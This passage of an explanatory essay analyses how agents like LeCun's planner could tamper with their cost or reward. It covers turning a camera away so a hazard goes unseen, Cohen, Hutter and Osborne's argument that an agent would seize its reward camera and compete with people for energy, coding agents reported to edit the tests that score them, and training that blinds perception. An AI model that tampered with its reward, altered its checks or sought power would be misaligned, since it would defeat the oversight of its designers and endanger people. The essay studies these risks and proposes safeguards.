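The training he describes could undo this. After an action, the agent waits for the next percept and trains its predictor to match the state it then perceives. If perception encodes only the new view, that state contains no cook once the camera has turned away. The predictor then learns to forecast what the camera will show instead of what will be in the world, so it predicts that turning the camera makes cooks disappear.

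Perception therefore needs a memory, and the training data must include people who go out of sight and come back. The model doesn't have to be very good at remembering hidden people to prevent the simplest trick, which is turning the camera away. If it assigns a probability p to the hidden cook still being there, and the blade term is proportional to p, turning the camera has a cost of 0.1 + 10p. This is higher than the cost of stepping away whenever p is above 9%.

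### Cohen's magic box

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) makes a more pessimistic argument about an agent that has to learn from its rewards what people want. In its example, a magic box displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera films the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent could explain its past rewards as matching the number on the box or as matching the number the camera sees, and both explanations fit all the data.

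To find out which is right, the agent can hold a piece of paper with another number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the number on the paper. From then on, the agent's best plan is to control what the camera sees and make sure nobody interferes. Cohen and Hutter wrote in The Decoder that more energy can always make the camera a little safer, so the agent would compete with people for all the energy on Earth.

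In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen goes through the assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and sees the value of testing those hypotheses.
3. It doesn't start with a strong bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended.
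4. The test is cheap.
5. The agent can gain enough power to secure its reward.

He says the third probably fails for a chess program, because "I get a reward for winning" is far simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that simulates a chess game. He has also designed an agent to violate the second.

An interviewer asked whether developers could cover the box during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen answered that the agent could conclude that its reward matches what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the "doesn't count" button. He left open whether enough such tricks could make that theory too complicated for the agent to consider.

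Such arguments assume that the agent pursues reward itself. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce agents like that, which would choose a reward without pizza over pizza without a reward. But he limits the claim to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a world model. *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports a reply by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner's argument doesn't defend LeCun's design, because its planner explicitly searches for the lowest predicted cost.

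LeCun's better reply is that his agent doesn't have to guess what its score stands for, because its designers supply the function and the planner applies it to predicted states. This works for the intrinsic cost, but the critic does learn from past scores. Suppose the robot once turned its camera away while a cook stood beside the blade. If perception lost track of her, the memory would have recorded a low cost afterwards, and the critic may learn that turning the camera away removes danger. Engineers could reduce this risk by correcting the memory whenever the camera turns back and shows the cook still there.

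### Tampering in practice

Everitt and colleagues wrote that the agents of their time mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously. They mentioned one possible exception, the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' moods to get more "likes". They also described a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves. A capable agent could use this bug to set its own score. For their grid-world results, they worked out the best strategy for each design, so the results don't show what trained agents would learn. They named REALab, a 2020 framework, as a way to test for tampering experimentally.

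Coding agents have since provided clearer cases. In 2026, Marklund and colleagues cited reports of agents that changed the tests meant to judge their code. These agents tampered with the function, because the tests compute the score. The reports show that agents can now find such shortcuts themselves, whereas Olds built the electrode for his rats. They are weaker evidence about LeCun's planner, which would gain nothing by rewriting the tests if it scored its plans with the original ones.

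### When training blinds the agent

The robot could also stop seeing the cook without planning to. LeCun writes that gradients of the cost, which the planner uses to improve its plans, can flow back through the world model, the planner and perception "for planning, reasoning, and learning". Learning changes the agent's networks, whereas planning changes only its imagined actions. If perception is trained to lower the cost, each dangerous scene trains it to perceive less danger.

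Suppose an image shows a blade very close to a cook, at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Perception multiplies this by a trainable number θ, which starts at 1, and the blade term multiplies the result by 5. The cost is C = 5 · θ · 0.9 = 4.5. An ordinary training step changes θ to

$$\theta - \eta\,\frac{\partial C}{\partial \theta}$$

where η sets the size of the step. With η at 0.1, θ falls from 1 to 0.55 and then to 0.1, and the cost falls from 4.5 to about 2.5 and then to 0.45. The cook hasn't moved, and nobody has touched the cost function.

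Perception also learns from prediction, which should stop it from discarding all information about the cook. But the cost can fall even if perception keeps all its information. The proofs about LeJEPA showed that training can rotate the latent state without making predictions worse. Even a weak gradient from the cost could therefore rotate the state until the network represents blades in a direction that doesn't affect the frozen term.

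LeCun's sentence allows this kind of learning but doesn't require it, and engineers can easily block it. They can treat the latent state as a constant in the cost calculation when training perception and the world model, so no cost gradient reaches either network's weights. Both networks then learn only from prediction errors. Planning still works because the gradient can pass through the world model to the actions without changing any weights.

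The critic needs the same block because it is trained to reduce the gap between the cost it predicts and the cost that follows. Without the block, training could close that gap by changing perception so that every state looks equally costly.

Blocking these gradients means the cost can no longer train perception to pick out the details that matter. Engineers could instead train perception to estimate dangers accurately, using force sensors or labelled distances. This training would penalise both missing a nearby blade and detecting one that isn't there.

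Even if engineers block cost gradients from perception's weights, the configurator could still affect what the cost measures, because it tunes perception for each task. If they train the configurator to lower the cost, it may learn settings that leave people out of the latent state. Engineers would have to block cost gradients from those settings too, or require perception to look for people during every task.
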